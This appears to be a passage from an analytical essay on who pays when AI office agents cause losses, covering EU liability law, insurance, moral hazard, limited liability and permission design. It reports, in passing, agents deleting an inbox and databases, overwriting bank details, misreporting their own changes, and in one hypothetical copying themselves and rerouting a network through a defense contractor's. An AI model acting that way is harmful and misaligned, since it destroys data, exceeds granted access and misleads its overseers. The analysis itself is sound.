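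A firm could still benefit indirectly. An injured person who can claim from the vendor has less reason to sue the firm. If the firm's insurer compensates the injured person first, the insurer may be able to take over the claim and recover the money from the vendor.

Products already on the market when the new rules start to apply stay under the old ones, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new rules. Vendors that regularly replace the model behind an agent may therefore not be able to rely on the old rules for long.

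EU countries have to write the directive into national law by December 9, and some will miss the deadline. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that many countries weren't progressing and that the published drafts already differed in meaningful ways, even though countries generally aren't allowed to make their rules stricter or looser than the directive. Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, Januschewsky reports. A directive doesn't directly give people a claim against a private company, so someone injured in a country that is late may have to rely on the older law at first.

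A second proposal, the European Commission's AI Liability Directive, would have been more useful to firms. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made negligence easier to prove in claims over AI, including claims by businesses. It might have made it easier for a firm to sue the company that trained the model, even if the two had no contract, but it wouldn't have made vendors strictly liable or abolished their liability caps.

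Some politicians want to revive the idea. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about bringing such rules back, including those in the centrist parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen.

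### Which insurance policy might pay

Since the vendor will usually pay little, the firm's insurance matters more. Three common kinds of business policy could apply:

- General liability insurance covers injuries and physical damage that the firm causes to others.
- Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions or E&O, covers clients' losses from mistakes in the firm's services.
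- Cyber insurance covers data breaches, and often the cost of restoring data and the income lost during an outage.

In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li sorts hypothetical accidents by type of insurance. If an agent leaks its login details and exposes internal documents, the claim falls under cyber insurance. If an agent misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person, the claim falls under professional liability. If two firms' agents exchange information during a shared task and one reveals information about its firm's clients, either policy could apply.

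Office agents also cause losses that no type of insurance clearly covers. Some cyber policies pay only after a security failure, such as a break-in, and an agent that deletes a database with valid permissions hasn't broken in. Others also cover accidental system failures, so a claim can depend on the policy's exact wording. Liability, cyber and theft insurance might all fail to cover the $100,000 that the purchasing department lost when its agent overwrote suppliers' bank details, because nobody sued the firm, hacked it or set out to steal the money.

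Most policies neither include nor exclude AI losses explicitly, which insurers call "silent" cover. Emily Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites a report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risk is silent. Lior told Douglas that existing policies already cover AI losses, as malpractice insurance does when a doctor uses AI.

An insurance policy that doesn't mention AI often helps the firm that bought it. If a careless worker causes a loss that the policy covers, the insurer generally has to pay whether or not the worker used an AI agent. American courts also tend to read unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it. But the insurer hasn't charged for the extra risk, so it has a reason to exclude AI when the policy comes up for renewal.

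### Exclusions and policies written for AI

In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard forms that many American insurers use, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage as well as for harms such as defamation. The exclusions define generative AI as a system that creates content or responses, including text and code. That probably includes an office agent, which acts by generating commands.

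The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies such as professional liability and directors' cover. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks. AIG told the newspaper it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time.

It is unclear how many policies now contain such wording. An insurer can get approval for an exclusion and never use it, or add it only for certain industries. The 90% figure doesn't show how common exclusions are, because it leaves out policies that exclude AI, which create no AI exposure for the insurer. Lior doubts that exclusions will spread as they did in the early days of cyber insurance, because AI has so many uses.

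A broad exclusion would be especially dangerous for a firm that doesn't know which agents its staff use. If a worker connects a personal agent to the customer database and the agent makes a mistake, the firm could lose its cover for that mistake, even though the insurer would have paid if the worker had made it by hand.

Some companies sell cover designed for AI instead. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. It could pay, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% when first tested to 85%. Such a policy suits a gradual decline better than a single disaster, because an agent that is still 95% accurate can delete a database in one of the remaining 5% of cases. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, has agents tested against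 its own safety standard and arranges insurance for those that pass.

### How insurance can make a firm less careful

Insurance creates moral hazard when it removes the firm's reason to prevent a loss. Suppose a firm has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a $1 million loss from its agents. Storing a backup where no agent can reach it would cost $3,000 a year and halve that chance, cutting the average loss by $5,000 a year. An uninsured firm should buy the backup, but a firm with full insurance at a fixed premium would save nothing by doing so.

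Insurers can restore some of that incentive in several ways. With a deductible, the firm pays the first part of each loss. A $100,000 deductible makes the backup worth only $500 a year to the firm, which isn't enough to justify buying it. If the insurer also caps its payment at $500,000 per loss, the firm bears the other $500,000 of a failure, and the backup is worth $2,500 a year. If a claim would also raise later premiums by a total of $150,000, the backup is worth $3,250 a year. The firm then has a reason to buy it, but only because a failure would leave it with half of the loss and higher premiums.

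Policy conditions can achieve the same thing more cheaply. The insurer could refuse to cover a firm without the backup, or take $4,000 off the premium of a firm that has one. Under full cover, the backup costs the firm $3,000 and saves the insurer $5,000, so the discount leaves each of them $1,000 better off. Both approaches work only if the insurer can check that the backup exists and that agents can't reach it.

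Policy conditions can also leave the firm without cover. If the policy requires a person to approve every deletion and a worker has switched off the approval step, the insurer may refuse to pay. The firm then bears the loss, though it may not have known the step was off.

None of this automatically affects the worker. A deductible comes out of the firm's budget, and the person approving the agent's commands may never have heard of it. A required approval step does change what the worker sees on screen, but the tests of people approving dangerous commands suggest that many would still approve them. An employer may also be tempted to recover deductibles and premium increases from staff, as in the *Duffus* case.

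### Can insurers price the risk yet?

To set a premium, an insurer needs a good estimate of how often agents cause losses and how large those losses are, but it has little data on either. In a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, reported by Douglas, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered AI-related losses. This shows that losses happen, but not how often they happen per agent or per task.

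Collecting better data takes time, and the agents change in the meantime. If one firm in 1,000 suffers a serious loss each year, an insurer would have to follow 10,000 firms for a year to see about ten. Even with ten losses, the true rate could plausibly be half as high or nearly twice as high. If vendors have replaced the model by then, those losses may be a poor guide to next year's, because the new model might be safer or customers might trust it with more dangerous tasks.

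Li identifies two further difficulties for insurers: agents leave thin records and behave unpredictably. The same instruction can produce different actions on different days. In Li's example, an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta, and it was hard to reconstruct afterward exactly what the agent had done and why. An insurer that can't establish why a loss happened will also struggle to judge which other customers might suffer the same loss.

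Legal uncertainty adds to the problem, since the price of a liability policy depends on when courts will make the customer pay. Douglas cites a July 2026 study of 559 federal court opinions in which AI played a role in the parties' arguments. It found that American courts had mainly applied existing legal rules instead of inventing new ones, which is more encouraging for insurers.

The hardest problem may be that one fault can hit many clients at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $1 million loss, and charges each of them $1,500. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer collects $15 million a year, expects to pay about $10 million, and has more than 20 losses in only about one year in 600. But if all the firms use the same model and would fail together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $10 billion in one year out of 1,000.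 The average yearly cost is still $10 million, but the $10 billion loss would almost certainly bankrupt the insurer.

Real agents will fall between these extremes, because firms give the same model different permissions and tasks. Even in ordinary software, a shared fault can spread widely. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%.

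Agents can also share a weakness through add-ons. Li describes a review that found 341 malicious add-ons in an online marketplace for OpenClaw. The add-ons had compromised more than 9,000 installations. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could afford a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company that used an agent, but not a vendor's mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

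An insurer can protect itself by buying its own insurance, by covering firms that use different models, or by paying less when one event hits many clients. Some cyber insurers already set separate limits for such events. If the insurer paid only $100,000 on each of the 10,000 policies after a shared failure, it would owe $1 billion instead of $10 billion. Each firm would still lose $1 million, and with $100,000 from its insurer and at most $50,000 from its vendor, it would have to cover at least $850,000 itself.

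## How far the comparison with limited liability holds

A firm that has to pay $850,000 after an agent's mistake may not have the money. If the firm is a company and goes bankrupt, its shareholders lose only what they invested, however much it still owes. This rule, limited liability, lets people profit from a risk without bearing all of its cost. A worker whose agent causes a $1 million loss seems to be in a similar position, because they can usually lose no more than a job and some savings.

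### Why shareholders' losses stop at their investment

Someone who pays $100 for shares risks $100. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, point out that the same is true of someone who lends the company $100 or sells it $100 of goods on credit. General partners are one of the few exceptions, because they may have to pay their partnership's debts with their own money.

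One explanation for limited liability is that people with money to invest often lack the skill to run a business. Suppose a retired teacher owns a few shares in each of fifty companies. If shareholders had to pay a company's debts, the teacher could lose their house if any one of the fifty failed. The teacher would have to watch the managers of all fifty, and the other shareholders too, because the teacher might owe more if the rich ones sold their shares. It would be safer to own shares in only one or two companies. Limited liability lets the teacher spread their savings widely and leave the running of the companies to others.

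Easterbrook and Fischel argue that limited liability also benefits companies. A share is worth the same to a rich buyer as to a poor one, so it can trade at a single price. Investors can buy a badly run company and replace its managers without risking their whole fortune, and the threat of a takeover gives managers a reason to do well. Managers can also try a promising but risky new product, because its failure won't ruin investors who own shares in many other companies.

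Limited liability leaves some of a company's losses with its creditors, the people it owes money to. Easterbrook and Fischel see little harm in this when the creditors chose to deal with the company. A bank can charge a higher interest rate, so that the company pays for the risk in advance, and a lender to a small company can ask the owner for a personal guarantee.

A pedestrian hit by the company's truck has no such chance to bargain. Easterbrook and Fischel accept that this is "a real cost of limited liability", but they think critics exaggerate it, because companies have a reason to insure. Managers want the company insured because, unlike shareholders who can invest in many companies, they have one job and could lose it if an accident bankrupted their employer.

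### The people who never agreed to the risk

In 1991 the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman argued in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that this cost was large enough to put limited liability for accidents in doubt. They start with a company whose only shareholder also runs it. The rule gives this owner a reason to spend too little on preventing accidents, and the owner may also enter a business that isn't worth running.

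For example, a business might earn its owner $30,000 a year but have a 1% chance each year of doing $5 million of harm to strangers. The expected harm is $50,000 a year, so on average the business leaves society $20,000 a year worse off. But if the company holds only $100,000, the owner's expected loss from an accident is $1,000 a year. The owner still expects to gain $29,000 a year, and so has reason to continue.

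Debt can make this worse because, when a company goes bankrupt in the United States, lenders with a claim on particular assets get paid before accident victims do. An owner can also close the company and take its money before harm that develops slowly comes to light. Hansmann and Kraakman report that state laws commonly let victims pursue the former shareholders for only three to five years after the company closes.

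Hansmann and Kraakman suggest making shareholders pay a company's unpaid accident claims in proportion to their holdings. Someone who owned one ten-thousandth of a company with $10 million of unpaid claims would owe $1,000. Because that amount wouldn't depend on the other shareholders' wealth, shareholders would lose much of their need to watch one another. Lenders and suppliers would still bear the risk they had agreed to. Two law professors, Alexander and Grundfest, criticized the idea, and Hansmann and Kraakman replied that the criticisms rested largely on the difficulty of enforcing such claims across state and national borders. That is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't show that accident victims are better off under the present rule.

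### Why an empty pocket weakens the threat of a lawsuit

Shavell (1986) shows in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that the problem arises whenever someone can cause more harm than they can pay for, whether or not company law limits their liability. A person with $30,000 treats a potential liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they would lose everything either way.

In Shavell's model, a person spends x on care, which leaves a chance p(x) of an accident that does L of harm. The best x for everyone together minimizes x + p(x) × L. A strictly liable person who owns only A and cares only about average outcomes instead minimizes x + p(x) × A. Their loss share is A / L, or 30% for the person with $30,000. They take too little care and do the risky thing too often.

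A negligence rule can reduce the first problem. Suppose care costs $1,200 and lowers the chance of the $100,000 accident from 5% to 2%. It is worth taking, because it prevents an average of $3,000 of harm. Under strict liability, someone with $30,000 would skip it, because it would cut their expected payment by only $900, from $1,500 to $600. Under negligence, a careful person pays nothing even if the accident happens, so care would save them the full $1,500 and they would take it.

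This matters for agents because, outside contract, most claims against the firms that use them depend on negligence. A firm with little money might still take the precautions a court would look for, but it would have less reason to take others. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, dispute the general claim that insolvency does less damage to accident prevention under negligence, so it would be unwise to rely on this advantage of negligence.

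### Evidence that a cap on losses changes conduct

In 1998 the US Supreme Court created an unusually good test of these theories. The federal Superfund law makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up, which costs an average of $43 million per site. When a subsidiary couldn't pay, some federal appeals courts had made its parent company pay as an "operator" because it controlled, or could have controlled, the subsidiary. Others held the parent liable only in narrow circumstances, such as fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader standards. The ruling freed parents of plants in some parts of the country from a liability that parents elsewhere had never faced, so the two groups can be compared.

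*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003. The data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. The study compared plants with the same parent and allowed for changes over time in the use of each chemical, so that a shift in one company's strategy wouldn't distort the result.

After the ruling, toxic releases into the ground rose by 5% to 9% in the affected regions compared with other regions. Plants without a parent company showed no such rise, which makes a local economic boom an unlikely explanation. Output didn't measurably change, but plants became at least 15% less likely to improve their production processes to reduce waste. The rise came from subsidiaries with weaker credit scores, whose parent companies had been the most likely to have to pay.

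The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Plants reported their own releases, and about 85% of observations showed no ground releases, which makes an average percentage change hard to interpret. Other waste-handling rules stayed in force throughout, so a change in liability might have a larger effect where nothing else restrains the company.

The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a much larger figure: each extra layer in a corporate group was associated with a 39% increase in toxic emissions. This is only an association, and companies with dirtier plants may be more likely to add layers.

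Schley, in a reply to Hansmann and Kraakman, calls limited liability a "phantom problem" and asks where all the uncompensated victims are. Some victims may never sue because they know the company has nothing left. The government also recovered only a fraction of each of its Superfund claims against three bankrupt companies, which Akey and Appel put at $4.8 billion for Lyondell, $3.6 billion for Asarco and $2.1 billion for Chemtura.

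*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) comes closer to a worker's position because it looks at what individual bankers could lose. It covers New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Under the older law, a banker's creditors could often reach property that his wife had brought into the marriage. New laws protected that property, but only for couples who married after the change. Two bankers in the same state could therefore have very different amounts at stake, depending on when they married.

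Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Bankers who married later were probably younger on average, which could explain some of the difference. But the effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability fell most, and youth alone wouldn't explain that.

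The evidence on banks is mixed. Bodenhorn, an economist who studied early American banks, found that they borrowed more relative to their capital after shareholders became liable for more of a failed bank's debts. One possible reason is that depositors and other lenders felt safer when they could also claim against the shareholders. This result doesn't directly contradict the New England study, because more borrowing isn't necessarily more reckless when more private wealth backs it. But it does show that people who deal with a bank also respond to its owners' liability, which can offset some of the effect on risk.

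### The worker's cap and the firm's cap

The same arithmetic applies to a worker with an agent. In the customer records example, a $60 check cuts the chance of a failure from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000, and the worker expects to lose $10,000 if a failure happens. If the agent could reach ten times as many records, a failure would cost $1 million instead of $100,000. The check would then be worth ten times as much to everyone combined, but no more to the worker.

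The table also includes a firm with $500,000 whose agent could do $5 million of harm to outsiders. The firm is liable for all of that harm, and the check cuts the risk by the same amount.

| Who decides | Total loss from a failure | What the decision-maker would lose | Loss share | What the check saves everyone | What it saves the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, smaller loss | $100,000 | $10,000 | 10% | $180 | $18 |
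| Worker, larger loss | $1 million | $10,000 | 1% | $1,800 | $18 |
| Firm | $5 million | $500,000 | 10% | $9,000 | $900 |

The worker skips the check however large or small the possible loss is. But skipping it leaves everyone combined $1,740 worse off when the possible loss is large and $120 worse off when it is small. Paying a specialist $1,000 to review the changes would be worthwhile for the larger loss, but the worker has no more reason to ask for one than with the smaller loss.

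The firm wants the $60 check despite its limited funds, because 10% of $5 million is still a lot of money. Its lack of money therefore doesn't explain why a worker skips the check. The firm's cap matters only for more expensive precautions. For example, the firm would skip a $3,000 rehearsal on a copy of the data that reduced the risk by the same amount, although the rehearsal would prevent $9,000 of expected harm.

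In practice a worker's penalty probably rises somewhat with the loss, since a manager who forgives a $100,000 mistake may not forgive a $1 million one. If dismissal were certain and cost the worker $50,000, they would again do the $60 check, but they would still skip one that cost $100 and saved everyone $1,800. A worker can't lose much more than the value of their job and savings, even where the law doesn't limit what they might owe.

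### Where employees differ from shareholders

Shareholders receive the profits when a risk pays off, and employees mostly don't. Suppose a gamble has an equal chance of earning a company $1 million or doing $3 million of harm. Counting everyone affected, it loses $1 million on average. A sole owner with $200,000 in the company would either gain $1 million or lose $200,000, an average gain of $400,000, so the owner has reason to take the gamble. An employee who would get a $5,000 bonus for success and lose $10,000 from failure would lose $2,500 on average, and so turns it down.

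A cap on losses therefore gives a typical employee little reason to gamble, but it does tempt them to save effort. The way an employee is paid can change this. Akey and Appel found that the rise in pollution came from companies whose executives' pay was especially sensitive to swings in the share price, which rewards them for taking risks. An employee with a large bonus for output has incentives closer to the owner's than one on a fixed salary does.

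The loss that a worker escapes usually falls first on the firm, not on a stranger. The firm resembles a bank that lends to a company, because it chose to employ people knowing that they make expensive mistakes, and it decides what they may do with an agent. Outsiders are in the position of the accident victims Hansmann and Kraakman worried about only if the firm escapes the loss too. That can happen when nobody was careless, when the law doesn't compensate that kind of loss, or when the firm has run out of money.

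Shareholders in a large public company have limited liability, but they don't make its daily decisions. Easterbrook and Fischel argue that small shareholders have neither the expertise nor the incentive to watch managers closely, and that limited liability makes it reasonable for them not to. A worker with an agent both makes the decision and has the capped loss, which is more like a small company run by its owner. Easterbrook and Fischel think the temptation to take excessive risks is much stronger in such companies. When American courts have made shareholders pay a company's debts, known as piercing the corporate veil, the company has almost always had only a few owners.

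But an employer can read the agent's logs, take away permissions and dismiss a careless worker. Hansmann and Kraakman's accident victims have no such powers, and they first hear of the company when it injures them. If a firm has these powers and doesn't use them, it has partly chosen to let the worker bear only a small share of the loss.

The case for protecting workers is different too. Limited liability helps shareholders because they can spread their risks. Someone who owns equal stakes in fifty companies loses 2% of their investment when one fails. Employees need protection because they can't spread their risks this way, and one who loses a job may lose their whole income.

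### One mistake repeated by many agents

Long before AI agents existed, employees could cause losses they couldn't pay for. A driver with a few thousand dollars in savings can wreck a truck worth $150,000 and injure several people. Agents increase how much one office worker can do in a day and how far a single error can spread.

Suppose a worker gives the same faulty instruction to ten agents, each handling a different client's records. If each agent causes a $100,000 loss, the total is $1 million, but the firm can dismiss the worker only once. A person working through the clients by hand would probably notice the problem after the first complaint, but agents running at the same time may cause all ten losses before anyone complains.

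When failures are unrelated, a worker who starts one unchecked update a day may well get through a year without a failure. A worker who starts ten a day has over a 99% chance of at least one failure in that year, and so has a much stronger reason to start checking. The cap on a worker's losses is therefore most dangerous when one decision controls many agents, or when a single agent can reach a lot of data.

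### Firms with little to lose

Shavell notes that vicarious liability reduces risk only to the extent that the second party, such as an employer, has assets at stake and can control the person who might cause the harm. A one-person company that runs on agents may have almost no assets, and its owner is also its worker.

Someone with $20,000 could set up a payroll service in which agents pay the staff of 200 small businesses. A traditional service of that size would need clerks and an office, and so more capital, some of which the victims of a mistake could claim. If the agents send $2 million to the wrong accounts, the new company can lose at most its $20,000, or 1% of the loss. The worker in the $1 million example bears the same share, but this company has no richer employer to pay the rest.

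The owner also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, if the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. For the payroll company, with $2 million of cover, the share would be 99%.

Companies have kept their assets small to avoid liability before. In research cited by Hansmann and Kraakman, Ringleb and Wiggins found that small firms formed at an unusually high rate in hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980. They attributed much of this to a wish to avoid liability, though they didn't report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil. The founder of an agent business may start small just because it is cheap, but the victims of a mistake still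 have few assets to claim against.

A larger firm could deliberately use the same structure by putting its riskiest agents in a subsidiary with very little money. Easterbrook and Fischel explain that the parent keeps the profits if things go well, and if they go badly, it lets the subsidiary go bankrupt and sets up another with the same managers. Because those managers keep their jobs with the parent, they have less reason to insist on insurance than the managers of an independent company. Courts are more willing to make a parent company pay than an individual shareholder, but they don't do so routinely.

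Customers can limit the problem by asking for proof of insurance before they hand over their payroll, or by choosing a supplier with more money. Some won't, because investigating a small supplier can cost more than the contract seems to justify. The employees whose wages go missing can't take these precautions, because their employer chooses the payroll company.

### Agents that nobody can trace

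A victim can't collect from anyone without knowing whose agent caused the harm. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, the essayist soniafpearson calls an agent "untethered" if nobody can practically trace its actions to a person or organization that the law can hold responsible. The essay describes several ways this could happen. Someone may release an agent on purpose, or start one and then die. An agent may start other agents, which start more, until nobody can connect the last one to the first. The owner may also be a shell company that a victim can find but that has no assets.

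Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that an owner who can't pay presents a different problem from an owner nobody can find. A company with $500,000 that victims can always identify bears all of a $100,000 loss, and its loss share falls to 10% only when the harm reaches $5 million. If victims can identify an agent's owner only one time in ten, the owner's loss share is 10% whatever the size of the accident and however rich the owner is. Requiring owners to hold more money would help only with those who can't pay, and keeping better records of who runs each agent would help only with those who can't be found.

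Ordinary office agents are usually easier to trace, because they act through a worker's account or one set up by the firm. That may not last if agents routinely pass work to each other. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who taps "Yes" to let an AI agent speed up their home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been connecting through a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, nobody admits to running the one that approved the change, and the person who tapped "Yes" is the only participant who can be clearly identified. A worker who gave a similar instruction at the office could easily be blamed.

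Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity connects an agent's action to a human, so that a court knows whom to hold responsible. "Thick" identity separates one AI agent from another, so that the law could penalize the one that caused the harm. They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. Every action taken in the company's name would carry a digital certificate traceable to those owners.

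The certificate would help the victim of an untraceable agent find someone to sue, but it wouldn't ensure that the A-corp had any money. If the payroll company were an A-corp with $20,000, the people who lost $2 million could prove which company had lost it and still recover no more than 1% of their loss from it. To get the rest, they would need a claim against its owners or an insurer.

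## Ways to make those who take the risk bear more of it

In the customer records example, the worker skips a $60 check that would prevent an average of $180 of harm, because they bear only 10% of the loss. Making them bear more would lead them to run the check only if a failure cost them at least about $33,300, which few employees could pay. An employer can also make the check cheaper, limit what a mistake can cost, or discourage unnecessary use of agents. The law can give the firm or the vendor more reason to take these steps by making them bear more of the loss.

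### Cheaper checks and smaller mistakes

Suppose the firm adds a preview that lists unusual changes first. If the check now takes only $15 of effort and catches as many mistakes, the worker will do it without any change in their share of the loss, because it saves them $18. The preview should read the proposed changes directly from the database, since an agent's own summary can be wrong, as it was in the blameless version of the van crash.

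Narrower permissions can make the check unnecessary. Suppose the agent can correct addresses and phone numbers but can't change bank details, send invoices or delete customers. If its worst mistake would now cost $5,000 instead of $100,000, the check prevents only $9 of harm on average. Skipping a $60 check is then sensible, even for someone who would bear the whole loss.

| | Expected loss per run | Cost of checking | Total |
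|---|---|---|---|
| Full access, no check | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| Full access, with the check | $20 | $60 | $80 |
| Loss limited to $5,000, no check | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Loss limited to $5,000, with the check | $1 | $60 | $61 |

The limit is worth having if it costs less than $70 a run, even in a firm where everyone checks. If nobody checks, it is worth up to $190 a run, or $47,500 over 250 runs. But if a worker starts 20 limited runs a day, together they create as much expected loss as one unchecked run with full access, so the firm may also need a daily limit.

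Arbel and colleagues describe how software could enforce such limits. An agent would carry a digital token that let it, for example, view network settings but not change them, or make purchases of up to $100. Anyone dealing with the agent could verify the token, and a larger purchase would fail. *Delegation Rights* recommends separate permissions for each kind of task, so that an agent allowed to summarize messages can't also send them. Users should also be able to withdraw a permission at any time, which would stop any action still in progress.

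Narrow permissions can get in the way of work. A worker who keeps running into them will ask for broader access, and a busy administrator may grant it permanently. Making extra permissions expire at the end of the day would reduce this problem.

Making actions reversible also limits the loss, as a separate backup would have done at PocketOS. But a backup can't retrieve an invoice emailed to a stranger, so a firm might hold outgoing messages for an hour. *Delegation Rights* recommends asking the user for a separate confirmation before actions that nobody can undo, such as some payments or legally binding submissions.

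### When a second approval helps

A second approval can catch what the worker missed, but it is often too expensive for routine tasks. After the worker has checked the customer records update, the chance of failure is 1 in 5,000. Having a colleague check it again costs another $60 and cuts that chance tenfold, which prevents an average of $18 of harm. The second check is worthwhile only if a failure would cost more than about $333,000.

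A second approval can also become a formality. Anthropic's paid testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands. Two equally inattentive reviewers would stop only about 25%, even if they missed commands independently. If the worker and the colleague each assume the other will read the list carefully, two approvals may be no better than one.

The best reply to this objection is to ask people for fewer approvals. Software can screen routine actions, leaving colleagues to review the few that are irreversible or where a mistake would do unusually serious damage. Fewer requests should also help colleagues stay alert, since the testers missed more as a session went on. Amazon's peer review for changes to live systems would work better if it covered only these serious cases rather than every small change.

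### Naming someone responsible

A firm can name one person who is responsible for each agent, so that nobody assumes a colleague is watching it. That person may then expect to bear more of the loss if the agent causes harm. This is fair only if they can narrow the agent's permissions, stop it and refuse an unrealistic deadline, because otherwise the firm has mostly picked someone to blame in advance.

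Darapaneni and colleagues point out that the person who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the component that caused the error, such as the agent's memory or document retrieval system, isn't. A firm should therefore record who configured the agent and who granted its access, as well as who approved its actions. If a worker approves a plausible change that the agent based on an outdated document, the firm can then also examine the part those other people played.

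### Charging teams for accidents or for risk

Charging a loss to the team that caused it gives coworkers a reason to care whether the work is checked. Suppose a team of ten shares a bonus pool, and the firm deducts $30,000 from it after a $100,000 failure. The worker loses $3,000 of bonus on top of the $10,000 they already expected to lose. The check now saves them about $23 on average, so they still skip it. But the team's total loss, including the worker's $10,000, would be $40,000, so the check saves the team $72 on average. That gives a team leader reason to insist on the check and give the worker time to do it.

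The nine coworkers would lose $27,000 between them for a risk they may not have chosen. This also externalizes risk, and it may encourage the team to hide an accident. Taking the money from the team's operating budget instead would protect their pay but weaken their reason to get involved.

The firm could instead charge for the risk before anything goes wrong. It might charge the team's budget $200 for each unchecked run and $20 for each checked one. A check that takes $60 of effort would then save the team $180. Unlike penalties for skipping checks, the charge also discourages unnecessary use. If a run is worth $70, the team would lose $10 by running it, even after checking, because the check and the remaining charge total $80.

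The charge should include harm to customers and outsiders, but a firm may count only what it expects to pay itself. If the firm would bear $40,000 of a failure, it might charge only $8 for a checked run. The run would then appear to earn the team $2, even though it leaves everyone together $10 worse off. The firm also needs a reasonable estimate of the risk and a way to verify that someone did the check.

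Holding back part of a bonus for a year or two can help with harm that takes time to discover, such as bank details that an agent altered months before anyone used them. But for the typical worker, the amount would have to be very large. The worker in the example would need another $23,300 at stake before the $60 check was worth doing. Deferred pay suits senior managers better because they have larger bonuses and often choose the deadlines, targets and permissions.

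### Why heavy penalties can drive agents into hiding

Large personal penalties also give workers more reason to use an agent secretly. Suppose a failure costs the worker $10,000 if the firm traces it to them. The firm traces every failure by an approved agent but only one in five by a secret one. An unchecked run then costs the worker an average of $20 with the approved agent and $4 with the secret one, so hiding it saves $16. If the penalty rises to $33,300, just enough to make checking worthwhile, the approved agent costs the worker about $67 a run with or without the check. The secret one costs about $13, so hiding it now saves about $53.

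Over half of the workers in Okta's survey had used AI tools without approval, so this is a serious objection. A firm can respond by punishing concealment more severely than honest mistakes and by being lenient with workers who promptly report accidents. It also has to make the approved agent useful enough that workers want to use it. But leniency gives workers less reason to check the agent's work, which is another argument for limiting the possible loss.

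### Negligence with a higher standard of care

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that the better people understand an agent they choose to use, the more care the law should expect of them. A firm that understood a simple agent's weaknesses and relied on it anyway would face something close to strict liability. A firm using a very complex agent would face a lower standard, because it couldn't fully judge the risk. Vendors would have good reason to explain their products' limitations, since a well-informed customer would bear more of the responsibility.

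In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Lawfare, 2025), Herbosch argues that today's agents are similar enough to ordinary products that existing American law can handle them with targeted changes. Vendors control the training, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost of safety across their customers through prices. But if a doctor relies on an AI tool despite knowing its error rate, it makes little sense to hold only the vendor responsible.

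American courts sometimes use the Learned Hand test, a rule of thumb that requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. Skipping the $60 check is careless when the check prevents $180 of harm, but not when the firm has limited the possible loss and the check prevents only $9. Courts rarely have figures this exact, and they also have to ask whether the harm was foreseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that a user can't always foresee what an agent will do, but predicts that negligence claims will become easier as the dangers become better known.

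It is also hard to prove that carelessness caused the harm, because even a well-designed agent makes mistakes. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical cases, which awards damages in proportion to the probability that the carelessness caused the harm. If there is a 30% chance that poor testing caused a $40,000 loss, the victim would get $12,000. Under the usual American standard, the victim would get nothing, because the poor testing must be more likely than not to have caused the loss.

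*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests making it easier to prove a vendor's fault. If a victim showed that an agent departed from published reliability methods or industry practice and that this led to the injury, the court would presume that the vendor was liable. The vendor could then try to prove that it had followed the applicable standards or, if there were none, had kept reasonable safeguards in place. This would help victims who can't inspect the agent, but it depends partly on standards that the industry is still developing.

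A worker's mistake can also defeat a claim against the vendor. Haykel reports that in four American states and Washington, D.C., people who are even 1% at fault for their own injury can recover nothing in negligence. In most other states, they lose the whole claim once their share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%. Unless lawmakers adjust these rules for agents, a vendor could avoid paying for its own mistake by pointing to a worker's careless approval.

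### Strict liability for the firm

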